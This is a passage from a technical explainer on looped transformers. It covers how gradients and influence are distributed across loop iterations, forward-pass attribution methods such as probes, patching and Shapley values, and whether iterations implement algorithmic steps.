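The lost gradients from dropping each term separately need not add up to 1, so Huginn's value of 0.90 at k = 1 doesn't mean that the last iteration supplies 10% of the gradient. If two terms have equal length and are at right angles, their sum is 1.41 times as long as either one. Dropping either term then gives a lost gradient of 0.71, and adding the two values would account for 141% of the gradient. When terms oppose each other, a single value can exceed 1. If the terms are 3 and −2, the full gradient is 1, and dropping the −2 gives a lost gradient of 2.

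Shares that add up to 100% can be computed from dot products. If g is the full gradient, the share of iteration t is

φ_t·g / |g|².

The terms sum to g, so their shares sum to 1, though some shares may be negative. When g covers only the shared block, the shares equal the SDI scores of an example on itself at one checkpoint, divided by the sum of those scores.

The dropped share and the lost gradient can differ considerably. For the smallest Parcae at 32 iterations, Merin reports that the gradient truncated to k = 1 is 0.46 times as long as the full gradient, and that the cosine between them is 0.61. The kept share, which includes the layers after the loop, is therefore about 0.46 × 0.61 = 28%. The dropped share is 72%, while the lost gradient is 0.81. At k = 4, the dropped share is only about 27%, while the lost gradient is 0.40.

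The gap arises because the terms change direction, especially near the output. Merin found that the backward signal causes this turning, not the way each iteration converts that signal into weight gradients. The signal also makes the last term longer than it would be if the terms faded steadily, by a factor of 2.5 on the smallest Parcae and 3.8 on Huginn. Much of the extra length points sideways and adds little to the sum, so a chart of the sizes |φ_t| would exaggerate the importance of the last iteration.

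Even without opposing terms, ρ doesn't determine how much of the gradient is lost. With ρ = 0.85 and k = 4, the rule gives 0.52, but Merin constructed arrangements with values from 0.24 to 0.91. The value is lowest when the dropped terms are at right angles to one another and the kept terms all point along the dropped terms' sum. It is highest when the dropped terms all point in the same direction and the kept terms don't.

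### Aligned terms and larger updates

The direction of each iteration's gradient term also affects the stability of training, because aligned terms enlarge each update to the shared weights. *DeepLoop* calculates that the resulting change in the output has R² parts, because all R iterations contribute to the update and all R then use it. Separate weights would give R parts. The total grows roughly in proportion to R if the parts are unrelated, and at most in proportion to R² if they align.

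*DeepLoop* sets its scaling for the aligned case. Each layer multiplies the incoming state by (2N)^p before adding its own output, where N is the total number of layer applications. *DeepLoop* also divides some of the initial weights by (8N)^p. A larger p reduces each update's effect on the output. *DeepLoop* uses p = 1/2, while an existing rule for deep networks with separate weights uses p = 1/4.

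The paper tests this choice on a small model with three iterations, trained at seven values of p with up to five random seeds for each. At p = 0.30, no run got past predicting tokens by their overall frequency. Three of five did at 0.50, and all five did at 0.55 and 0.60. These results roughly fit the theory, but the paper doesn't measure how well the terms line up, so the failures might have another cause.

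Fading also limits how large the aligned sum can become. If each term is 0.8 times as large as the one after it, even perfectly aligned terms add up to less than five times the last one, however many iterations the model runs. The R² case requires early terms to stay large, as they do in Ouro. *DeepLoop*'s language models repeat their whole stack of layers, as Ouro does, so the worst case may be more relevant to them than to Huginn.

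### Changes during training

The spread of the gradient also changes during training. Merin fine-tuned four models on GSM8K and measured them again after 300 steps. The lost gradient fell by 0.18 to 0.22 on the smallest Parcae and by 0.07 to 0.16 on the Part II models, but by at most 0.03 on SmolLM2. For the first three models, it fell by about as much on problems they hadn't trained on, so memorising the training problems doesn't explain the change.

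Part of the fall came from outside the loop. When Merin froze the shared block and trained only the layers after it (and, on Parcae, the input embedding table), about half of the fall still occurred on two models and 14% on a third. The layers after the block determine the backward signal that enters the loop, so changing them can redistribute the gradient even if the block stays the same.

The choice of text can also change the lost gradient by up to 0.12, so the values in the table describe particular checkpoints on particular texts. This matters for SDI because it adds up scores from checkpoints where the gradient may have been spread differently.

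### Does a large lost gradient make truncation costly?

Truncation can drop most of the gradient and still do little harm to training. Merin measured this harm as the fraction of the benefit of training the loop that truncation removes. On the smallest Parcae, k = 1 had a lost gradient of 0.81 but removed 22% of the benefit, and k = 4 had a lost gradient of 0.40 but removed only 2%. On SmolLM2, k = 1 removed about 1%.

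Merin then used a curve fitted on Parcae to predict the cost for the two Part II models at k = 1, 2 and 4, with an average error of 0.037. Assuming that each model would have the same cost as Parcae at the same k gave an average error of 0.036 and required no gradient measurements. The test had only six settings, so it can't rule out that the lost gradient contains some extra information about cost.

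The curve did less well in an earlier test. Mixing each iteration's output with its input raised SmolLM2's lost gradient at k = 1 from 0.36 to 0.65. The curve predicted a penalty of 5% to 8%, but the actual penalty stayed at about 1% or less. Merin's explanation is that the mixing mostly shortened the truncated gradient without changing its direction, and the Adam optimiser largely undoes a consistent change in length. Merin proposed this only after seeing the result, and a prediction based on it did worse on the Part II models.

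These were short fine-tuning runs on trained models, whereas Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch in nearly 600 runs, varying the numbers of forward and backward iterations separately. They fitted a formula for how many parameters a looped block is worth in an ordinary model. For eight iterations, it gives about 2.8 times the block's actual parameters with full backpropagation, 2.6 times with gradients through the last four iterations, and 1.5 times with gradients through only the last. Training therefore keeps most of the benefit when it omits the gradient terms from the first four iterations, but not when it uses only the last iteration's term.

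If the number of iterations is fixed, truncating backpropagation is worthwhile because the saved computation can be used for a larger model or more data. When Xiong and colleagues could also choose the number of iterations, full backpropagation through fewer iterations gave better results for the same computation.

### The loop-counter hypothesis

Kaissis and colleagues found that the gradient was strongly concentrated in the last few iterations, which led them to propose that a model can keep track of its progress through the loop. They studied their 328-million-parameter chat model, a looped version of the open-source Nanochat. Its layers are arranged like Huginn's, with input injection. They trained it with a varying number of iterations, averaging four, and truncated the gradients to the last four iterations.

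They used a full backward pass to measure the influence of GSM8K training examples on GSM8K test examples, running the model for between 2 and 16 iterations. Influence grew almost exponentially towards the end of the loop, and the last iteration usually supplied at least half of the total. Nearly all the influence came from the last few iterations, however many the model ran.

Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the hidden state contains an implicit "loop step counter" and that the model "knows what the four last loop steps are", although it never receives the iteration number. They note that accuracy on GSM8K also stops improving after four iterations, and they leave further investigation to future work.

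Nothing in the forward pass indicates how many iterations remain. Given the same initial state, iteration 12 receives the same input and applies the same weights whether the run ends at iteration 12 or 16. Its influence is large in the shorter run but small in the longer one, and this difference must come from the backward pass, which starts wherever the run ends. The hidden state could record how many iterations have passed, but that count wouldn't identify the last four iterations of a run whose length can vary.

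A settled state and a fading backward signal would produce the same pattern without any counter. The running example at w = 0.5 has a single weight and settles at 2, yet its gradient is distributed much like Nanochat's influence:

| Iterations | Share of the last iteration | Share of the last four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 100% |
| 8 | 51% | 96% |
| 16 | 50% | 94% |

Settling would also explain why accuracy levels off. If the hidden state barely changes after iteration 4, the read-out layers give almost the same answer after iteration 16 as they do after iteration 4.

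This explanation is inferred from the gradient formula and from measurements on other models; Kaissis and colleagues do not report it as a finding. It requires Nanochat's influence to fade by about half per iteration, much faster than Huginn's backward signal does. The SmolLM2 conversions make this rate plausible. Like Nanochat, they are ordinary transformers adapted to loop and trained through the last four iterations, and their signal shrinks to 0.35 or 0.38 of its size per iteration. Nanochat's training may also have encouraged its loop to settle. Merin cites experiments in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* in which truncated training made a loop settle only when it had input injection.

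### Measurements that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of the settling explanation is to check whether Nanochat's hidden state settles. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) defines a fixed-point gap, which measures how far the hidden state is from a fixed point of the shared block. A gap close to zero after about four iterations would support the explanation. If the state kept changing substantially while accuracy stayed flat, that would count against it.

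Researchers could also record the backward signal for runs of 8, 12 and 16 iterations and align the three curves at the final iteration. If the state has settled, the curves should match over the last few iterations. They should differ there if the block's behaviour depends on how many iterations have passed.

Finding a counter requires looking at the hidden state. Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier, on hidden states and test whether it predicts the iteration number on new texts after accuracy has levelled off. Success would show that the state contains the number, but not that the model uses it. To test that, they could replace the state after iteration 12 with the state after iteration 6 from the same text, then run a fixed number of further iterations. This change should affect the later computation or the output if the model relies on a counter, but make almost no difference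 if the relevant part of the state has settled by iteration 6.

Even if the settling explanation is correct, the concentration of influence in the last iterations doesn't show that they do most of the computation. In the 16-iteration example, the first four iterations take the state from 0 to 1.875, which is 94% of the way to its final value, but they supply only about 0.02% of the gradient because later iterations would correct almost any small change made that early. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, prove a related result: once the state reaches a fixed point, comparing the Jacobians of later iterations reveals nothing about the computation that led there. They instead record the first iteration at which the decoded answer reaches its final value and stays there, which requires only the forward pass.

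## How can an iteration's contribution be measured in the forward pass?

A gradient estimates the effect of a small change. In the forward pass, we can measure an iteration's contribution more directly by splitting the output into a sum, reading the hidden state before the loop ends, or altering one iteration and letting the rest run. In the running example, these methods give different answers for the same iteration, although every calculation is exact.

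### Linear recurrences

Suppose each iteration multiplies the state by a factor a_t and adds an input x_t, so that h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + x_t. If h_0 = 0, substituting each state into the next gives

h_3 = a_3a_2x_1 + a_3x_2 + x_3.

Each term is one iteration's input multiplied by all the later factors. This holds for any number of iterations, and also for vectors, with matrices in place of the factors. Removing one or more inputs changes the output by exactly the sum of their terms.

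The running example, h_t = w·h_{t−1} + 1, has this form. At w = −0.5 the terms are 0.25, −0.5 and 1, which add up to the output, 0.75. Each term measures the effect of the constant 1 added at one iteration, not the effect of the weight.

State-space models process text or video with a recurrence of this kind in place of attention. In Mamba, a widely used design, one channel of a layer computes

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t,

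where t is now the position in the sequence. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence and found that the input x_j contributes

C_t A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{j+1} B_j x_j

to the output y_t. The factor in front of x_j shows how strongly position t draws on position j, much as an attention weight does in a transformer. They arranged these factors in a table for each channel and adapted explanation methods designed for attention to work on the tables.

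However, Mamba computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the input, so the sum is exact only for the coefficients of one run. Suppose x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 1, and the layer halves its old state when x_2 = 1 but keeps all of it when x_2 = 0. The final state is 2 + 1 = 3, and the term for x_2 is 1. Yet setting x_2 to 0 raises the state to 4 instead of lowering it to 2, because the term includes what x_2 adds but not its effect on how much of x_1 the layer keeps.

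The unrolled terms are more reliable for a change made directly to the state, which does not alter the coefficients. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) tested this on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Young made small additions to the layer's state and predicted how each would change a later token's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. The prediction is the product of three numbers: the product of the intervening forget gates, how strongly the later position reads the addition, and how well the addition matches the token's output weights. Across eight learned directions, the median R² between predicted and measured changes was 0.98 (1 is a perfect prediction), but the formula failed on Mamba-2.

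### Adding up the updates of a looped transformer

A transformer block isn't linear, but part of its update can be. Prairie and colleagues write one iteration of a looped model as

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B e + R(h_{t−1}, e),

where A and B are matrices, e is the injected input and R covers everything nonlinear. If r_t is the value of R recorded at iteration t, the final state is A^τ h_0 plus, for each iteration, A^{τ−t}(B e + r_t). This sum is exact, but r_t depends on the state that the earlier iterations produced. Deleting r_2 from the sum leaves r_3 as it was, whereas deleting r_2 from a real run would change r_3 and everything after it.

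According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, this form fits Parcae and ordinary models converted to loop, but not Ouro or Huginn. Both normalise the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

A simpler sum works for any network. The final state is the initial state plus every iteration's update:

h_τ = h_0 + (h_1 − h_0) + (h_2 − h_1) + … + (h_τ − h_{τ−1}).

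In the running example, the updates are 1, −0.5 and 0.25. They also add up to 0.75, but the first iteration's contribution is 1 in this sum and 0.25 in the unrolled recurrence. The two sums differ in how they count changes to information already in the state. The third update, 0.25, is the new constant 1 plus a change of −0.75 to what was already there.

In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) considered both sums for networks that read a sentence word by word. They rejected plain updates because these assume that everything accumulated so far passes on unchanged, while such networks are designed to discard some of it. Their method, REAT, subtracts from the new state only the part of the old state that the network kept, then multiplies the remainder by the proportions kept at all later words. The resulting scores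 add up to the logit. REAT is exact for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent layer, and approximate for the older LSTM. Even in a GRU, what the network adds at one word depends on the state left by earlier words, so a word's score isn't due to that word alone.

#### From the state to the output

Splitting the final state by iteration doesn't fully measure each iteration's effect on the output, because the output head usually normalises the state before reading it. Suppose two iterations add (3, 0) and (0, 4), giving the state (3, 4). Its length is 5, so normalising gives (0.6, 0.8). If the head reads only the first number, the second iteration seems to contribute nothing. But without it the state would be (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0), and the output would rise from 0.6 to 1.

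The usual shortcut, direct logit attribution, keeps the normalisation factor fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared it with the exact direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting a component's output from the final state and reapplying the output head. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to run without normalisation, the error was zero.

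Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, had the same problem with a Mamba-based video classifier. Contributions measured along the classifier's weights add up exactly to the logit, but this method also credits contributions that only lengthen the vector, even though normalisation cancels any change in length. They remove the part of the classifier's direction that causes this, which was 32% to 44% of the whole, and measure contributions along the direction that does change the logit.

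Direct effects also leave out how later computation changes a contribution before it reaches the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later attention heads can amplify or cancel a contribution, and cancellation can even give the direct score the wrong sign. Later nonlinear layers can also make a contribution that looks irrelevant to the answer matter. Both problems are worst for early layers, so in a looped model they should be worst for early iterations, whose updates pass through the whole block many more times.

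### Reading the state with a logit lens or a probe

The logit lens applies the model's own output head to the hidden state after iteration t, which shows what the model would output if the loop stopped there. In the running example, the output is the state itself, so the readings are 1, 0.5 and 0.75. The lens requires no training, and at the last iteration it reproduces the model's real output. Huginn has two more layers between the loop and the head, so a researcher has to choose whether to run them before applying the head.

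A state can also contain information that the head can't decode. To test whether a simple classifier can extract this information, researchers train one, called a probe, on hidden states from many texts, each labelled with a known fact.

High probe accuracy alone doesn't establish this, so a probe needs a control. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to follow a chain of links through a shuffled list and used linear probes to look for each intermediate stop. As a control, they trained a second set of probes on shuffled labels, which have no connection to the states. Their measure, selectivity, is the real probe's accuracy minus the control's, and they count a stop as decodable when selectivity reaches 0.5. With 16 possible stops, guessing is right about 6% of the time, and the control probes' accuracy never exceeded 19%.

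Each of their prompts contained five questions about the same list. If questions from one prompt had appeared in both the training and test sets, having trained on the list could have raised the probe's test accuracy. Their main analysis therefore trained the probe on 4,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. They also probed an untrained model, and accuracy stayed within 0.008 of chance, which shows that the signal came from the model's training.

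Finding out whether the model uses the information requires changing the computation.

### Skipping an iteration

Skipping iteration t means passing h_{t−1} straight to iteration t + 1. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) applied this kind of test to image classifiers built from residual blocks, each of which adds its output to the running state. It deleted blocks from trained networks and found that the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. A signal can pass through each block or bypass it, so a network with 54 blocks has 2^54 possible paths. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error was only around 0.2. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error smoothly.

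These experiments are informative because every block has its own weights. In a looped network every iteration applies the same function, so skipping any one of three iterations leaves two applications of it. The running example outputs 0.5 whichever iteration we skip, and swapping two whole iterations changes nothing. Skipping therefore shows what the model would output with one fewer iteration, but it can't distinguish the iterations unless something else differs between them, such as an iteration number given to the block or stored data from the first iteration that later ones read.

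*From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping a single layer inside the block considerably worsened a fully looped model on two tests, while a model that looped only its middle layers was more robust.

Skipping an iteration may also produce a run unlike any in training. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of K iterations, each of which moves the state 1/K of the way towards the block's output. Skipping one of four iterations leaves three steps of 1/4, whereas the same model set to three iterations takes three steps of 1/3, as it did in training.

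### Changing the weights at one iteration

A researcher can also change the weights at one iteration while the others keep the shared weights. The resulting change in the output shows how much it depends on the weights at that iteration. The per-iteration gradient term φ_t measures the same dependence, but only for very small weight changes.

With separate copies of the weight, the running example's output is 1 + w₃ + w₃w₂. At w = −0.5 it is 0.75. Setting w₂ to zero gives 0.5, a change of −0.25, and setting w₃ to zero gives 1, a change of +0.25. Setting w₁ to zero has no effect, because w₁ multiplies h_0 = 0. The gradient predicts each single change exactly here (for w₂, φ_2 × 0.5 = −0.25), because the output is linear in each copy. A transformer isn't linear in its weights, so the gradient's prediction would be an approximation.

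The result also depends on how many weights change. If a looped block only adds its layers' outputs to the state, setting all of its weights to zero at one iteration makes it add nothing, which is the same as skipping the iteration. The effect on the output is then identical whichever iteration is chosen, even in a model whose gradient is concentrated in the last few iterations. Changing only one layer or attention head at a single iteration avoids this, because the rest of the block still runs and the effect depends on which iteration is changed.

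### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run, the donor, into another and lets the second run finish. If the output moves towards the donor's, the later iterations use something in the copied state.

Copying too much of the state makes the test trivial. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) explains that the hidden state is the only channel from one iteration to the next in its looped model. Replacing the whole state in such a model continues the donor's run. In the running example, a donor that starts from h_0 = 4 has the states −1, 1.5 and 0.25. Copying either its first or its second state into the original run gives 0.25, the donor's output. A full copy is more informative with input injection, because the original text enters at every iteration and may pull the output back towards that of the original run.

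Sesodia and colleagues copied the state from a donor prompt at only two token positions, the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit. The donor prompt had the same list of links but a different starting point. If the remaining iterations continue the donor's walk and give the donor's answer, those two positions carry the model's current place in the chain.

Patches also measure different things depending on what researchers copy. An attention head computes a pattern, which sets how much it draws on each position, and applies it to the values stored at those positions. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, patched the two separately. Suppose the donor's head looks up C in a list containing C→D, while the receiving run looks up A in a list containing A→B and C→E. Copying the head's output should bring in the donor's answer, D. Copying only the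 pattern should make the head attend to C in the receiving run's list and return E. In Ouro, which they had fine-tuned for a similar task, output patches gave D in 93.8% of cases and pattern patches gave E in 71.1%, so a patch can change where a head attends without bringing in the donor's values.

### Interactions between iterations

In the running example, setting w₂ to zero changes the output by −0.25 and setting w₃ to zero changes it by +0.25. Setting both to zero changes it by +0.25, although the separate effects add up to 0. They differ because the product w₃w₂ contributes 0.25 to the output and vanishes if either copy is zero, so adding the separate effects counts its loss twice.

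In a trained model, later iterations can also repair damage. Wang and Reid identified a direction in Ouro's hidden state that carries a concept from the prompt, and removed it only during the second iteration. All 42 answers they tested stayed the same. When they removed ten directions during that iteration, only 6 of the 42 stayed the same. Their explanation is that the following iterations can rebuild the concept after the narrow removal but not after the wide one. The narrow test alone would therefore have made the second iteration's state look unimportant.

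The effects of different iterations can also overlap. In Huginn, removing one direction in only the last of several stretches of the loop left 17 of 28 answers intact, the same number as removing it in every stretch.

#### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint effect among interacting parts. Each part's share is the change in the output from removing it, averaged over every order in which the parts can be removed one at a time.

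Since w₁ has no effect in the running example, only the order in which w₂ and w₃ are removed matters. Removing w₂ first changes the output by −0.25, and then removing w₃ changes it by +0.5. Removing w₃ first changes the output by +0.25, and then removing w₂ changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders splits the interaction equally between the two copies and gives −0.125 for w₂ and +0.375 for w₃, which add up to the joint effect of +0.25.

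*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) lists four properties that only this division combines. The shares add up to the total, and parts that play identical roles get equal shares. A part that never changes the quantity gets zero. If the quantity is a sum of two others, each part's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

If removing an iteration means skipping it, all iterations of a loop play identical roles, so the equal-shares property gives them the same Shapley value. In the running example, skipping all three iterations changes the output from 0.75 to 0, so each has a Shapley value of −0.25. The values can differ only if the removal does something different at each iteration, as zeroing a single weight copy does.

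The exact calculation needs a run for every combination of removed parts. Ouro's four iterations give 16 combinations, while 32 iterations would give about 4.3 billion, the figure *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives for the 32 layers of an ordinary language model. The standard remedy is to average over a random sample of removal orders, as Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*. Each sampled order requires at most one run per iteration, plus the unaltered run.

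The values also depend on what replaces the removed part. To decide how far to compress each layer of a language model, *All for 1-Bit* (2026) shrinks layers instead of deleting them, and measures the whole model's loss for different combinations of shrunken and intact layers. Its values therefore describe how compression affects the loss. Zeroing a weight copy is a more drastic change, and many combinations of zeroed and intact copies produce networks very unlike the trained one.

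*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applies Shapley values to a recurrent network that detects bank fraud from a customer's sequence of logins and transactions. It removes an event by replacing it with average values from the training data. The events' scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real sequence and its output on a sequence made up entirely of average values. To limit the number of combinations, the method merges older events that matter little into one group. In sequences that the model flagged as fraud, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average.

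REAT and TimeSHAP score input positions, not loop iterations. A looped transformer has no separate input event at iteration 5 to replace. A researcher could replace the injected input there, but that would measure the input's contribution at that iteration rather than the contribution of the block's computation.

### Three different quantities

For the running example at w = −0.5, the measures compare as follows. All but the gradient column show changes in the output:

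| Iteration | Gradient term φ_t | Weight copy set to zero | Shapley value of the weight copy | Iteration skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.375 | −0.25 |

The first iteration has a gradient term of zero, and removing its copy of the weight has no effect. But skipping the whole iteration lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.5, because the iteration also adds the constant 1, which later iterations use. The gradient of a weight at one iteration, the effect of removing that weight there, and the effect of removing the whole iteration are different quantities, and a zero for one doesn't imply a zero for the others.

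## Does each iteration carry out one step of an algorithm?

A gradient term or a patching result shows how much an output depends on an iteration, but not what the iteration computes. Skipping an iteration doesn't show what it computes either. When Zhang and colleagues skipped single iterations in 50 small looped models, every correct answer stayed correct, whether or not the model could handle longer inputs. Researchers therefore use tasks with known intermediate answers and check when each one appears in the hidden state.

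One view to test is that the shared block has learned a single step of a procedure, such as following one link in a chain, and each iteration performs that step once more. The other is that a looped model is a deep network whose layers happen to have equal weights, with the work spread over its total depth in whatever way resulted from training, regardless of where one iteration ends and the next begins. Only the first view predicts that each iteration performs a fixed number of steps and that extra iterations will take the procedure further.

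On both views, the block is the same function at every iteration, but a fixed function can affect different states differently. For example, a block that applies the rule "follow a link if any remain, otherwise do nothing" follows a link at some iterations and does nothing at others. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number of iterations a model runs. One iteration updates every token position at once, so it need not correspond to one step of the task.

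### Parity and a four-state cycle

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One procedure for computing it reads the bits in order and stores only the parity so far, switching it at every 1. This procedure is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, and it needs only two states.

Kaissis and colleagues trained a looped transformer with a one-layer block and input injection to compute parity. For a string of n bits, the loss used the answer after iteration n, so the model had one iteration per bit. The model trained on strings of up to 21 bits and was right on every 40-bit test string.

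Kaissis and colleagues then ran the model on the alternating string 0101… and computed its SDI scores, which split the influence of training examples over the iterations. The scores rose and fell with a period of four iterations. The logit margin, which measures how strongly the output favours one answer, had the same period, but its sharp rises came one iteration after the SDI peaks. Hidden states four iterations apart pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.95. When they sorted the states into four clusters, the model moved through the clusters in a nearly perfect cycle.

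But the alternating string has this period built in:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The parity repeats every four bits, and each combination of bit and parity occurs once per cycle. A model that ran the two-state procedure and also stored the latest bit would therefore pass through four states on this input. The cycle fits the procedure, but it doesn't show that the automaton has four states. It also doesn't show which direction the model reads in, because the parities counted backwards from the last bit also repeat every four bits (1, 1, 0, 0).

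A model that counted its iterations in fours would produce the same cycle, and Wu and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. They trained similar parity models that received the input only at the first iteration. On generated strings of many lengths, accuracy depended on the iteration at which they read the answer, in bands that repeated about every four iterations. An alternating input can't explain these bands, but Wu and colleagues caution that the bands don't establish that the hidden state oscillates. Testing a string of ones would help to separate the explanations, because its parity has a period of two, while a counter would keep its period of four.

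Kaissis and colleagues also replaced the model's output head with a lookup table that assigns a parity to each cluster. They built the table from a few alternating strings, and it was right on all the other alternating strings they tried. With the same clusters, it was right about 93% of the time on the 40-bit test set. Guessing would give 50%, so clusters found on alternating strings are also informative about ordinary strings.

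However, the table uses a final state that the full transformer has already computed. It doesn't use the transitions between clusters, so it can't show whether the model moves between them as an automaton would. To test the automaton, one could predict each new cluster from the previous cluster and the next bit, on random strings. The 7% error rate also shows that the clusters leave out something the model's own head uses, since that head made no errors.

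### A staircase of intermediate answers

Sesodia and colleagues used a chain-following task with more intermediate answers. The listed links form a 16-node cycle, and each question asks for the node 1 to 15 links after a starting node. The training loss never used the intermediate nodes as targets for the layers inside the loop.

They compared a four-layer block that runs eight times with an ordinary transformer of 32 separate layers. The looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one 25.7 million. The table gives the number of training runs that solved all 15 distances:

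| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24 | – | 2 of 5 |

The rows after the first show that 32 separate layers can also represent a solution, but training finds it under fewer conditions than for the looped model. The first row alone would wrongly suggest that only the looped model can solve the task. Besides sharing weights, the looped model starts with some of its weights at zero and receives the iteration number as an extra input, although three of four runs without that input still solved the task.

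The two kinds of model reach the answer in different ways. At a learning rate of 0.0003, Sesodia and colleagues trained probes on questions that require four links and recorded the first layer at which each node became decodable:

| Model and training run | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
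| Separate layers, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Separate layers, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Separate layers, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped model, the nodes appear in order, a few layers apart, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In the model with separate layers, nearly all of them appear in the last quarter of the network. This favours the view that the block repeats a procedure, because a deep network with separate layers doesn't space the nodes out this way by default.

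This evidence isn't conclusive, though. The model with separate layers also produced a staircase when trained with the extra losses, so sharing weights isn't the only way to get one. And the probes read only the position just before the answer, so they could have missed useful computation that the separate layers did earlier at other positions, such as joining links into longer ones.

Some looped models had no visible staircase either. One model with a two-layer block and 16 iterations answered 99% of eight-link questions correctly, although nodes 2 to 7 never became decodable. The logit lens was less reliable than the probes. The output head gave the current node during the walk in only one run per block size, and in the others it gave only the final answer.

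#### Does the model use the intermediate answers?

Sesodia and colleagues tested this with their two-position patches. When the donor and receiving prompts had the same list of links, two of three looped models gave the donor's answer every time if the copy came after the second iteration or later. The third model did so only if the copy came after the sixth iteration. The remaining iterations therefore continue from the copied state.

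The results were much less clear-cut when the lists differed. If each iteration looked up the current node in the prompt, the receiving run should continue from the copied node along the links in its own prompt. This happened at most 19% of the time in one of the five models, and no more often than chance in the other four. The copied state may contain a place in the donor's list instead of a node's name, or it may conflict with what the receiving run has stored at other positions. In either case, the step would be more complicated than reading the current node and replacing it with the next.

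*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering in models that have learned the links as facts. The researchers used looped transformers from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). Each question names a starting entity and a series of relations to follow, and the model has to recall each entity along the way from its weights. Probes could decode these entities in the order of the chain.

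They also patched more narrowly, replacing only the part of the state from which a probe reads the current entity, at a single token position. Later entities changed within one further iteration, and the final answer changed too. As a control, they took the replacement from a question that reached the same entity through different relations. The original answer then stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases, so the effect depended on the entity rather than the relations used to reach it. Both questions draw on the same stored facts, so this test avoids the problem of conflicting lists.

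### What sets the number of steps per iteration?

Sesodia and colleagues varied the number of iterations while keeping the total at 32 layer applications. On eight-link questions, a two-layer block with 16 iterations followed about one link per iteration in two of three runs and finished by iteration 12. A four-layer block with eight iterations also averaged about one link per iteration, although the first link took two iterations and a later iteration covered two links. An eight-layer block with four iterations necessarily covered several links in one iteration. They conclude that the number of links followed per iteration adapts to the number of iterations available.

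However, the length of the block also changed. In all three cases the walk took roughly 24 to 32 layer applications, or three to four per link. A deep network that needed a few layers for each link would give the same results, regardless of where the boundaries between iterations fell.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the number of iterations without changing the block. In their main task, each token stands for a way of rearranging four objects. At every position, the model has to output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They decoded the answers after each iteration and found that the correct ones formed an unbroken run from the start of the sequence. The end of this run, which they call the computation frontier, moved forward at a steady speed:

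| Iterations allowed in training for n tokens | Positions required per iteration | Median positions solved per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, the speed was almost exactly proportional to the speed that training required, so training seems to produce the slowest procedure that finishes in time. However, parity models never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 bits per iteration. Zhang and colleagues explain that combining several bits is no harder for the block than combining one. Models also learned a compromise speed when the required speed varied with input length.

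To check that the frontier reflects real dependence between positions, they replaced the state at one position partway through the loop and let the run finish. Damage to an earlier position did not affect positions the frontier had already passed, but it spread to those the frontier had not yet reached. The boundary between these two groups moved at the speed measured from the outputs.

The same procedure can also change speed. Zhang and colleagues took models that solved one position per iteration and trained them further with fewer iterations, which at least doubled their speed. Training fast models with more iterations slowed them from 2.4 positions per iteration to 1.2. This worked in every run, including those on a harder task with 60 rearrangements of five objects, which only 8 of 22 runs had learned from scratch. This suggests that the models kept what they had learned about combining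 rearrangements and changed how much combining they did in each iteration.

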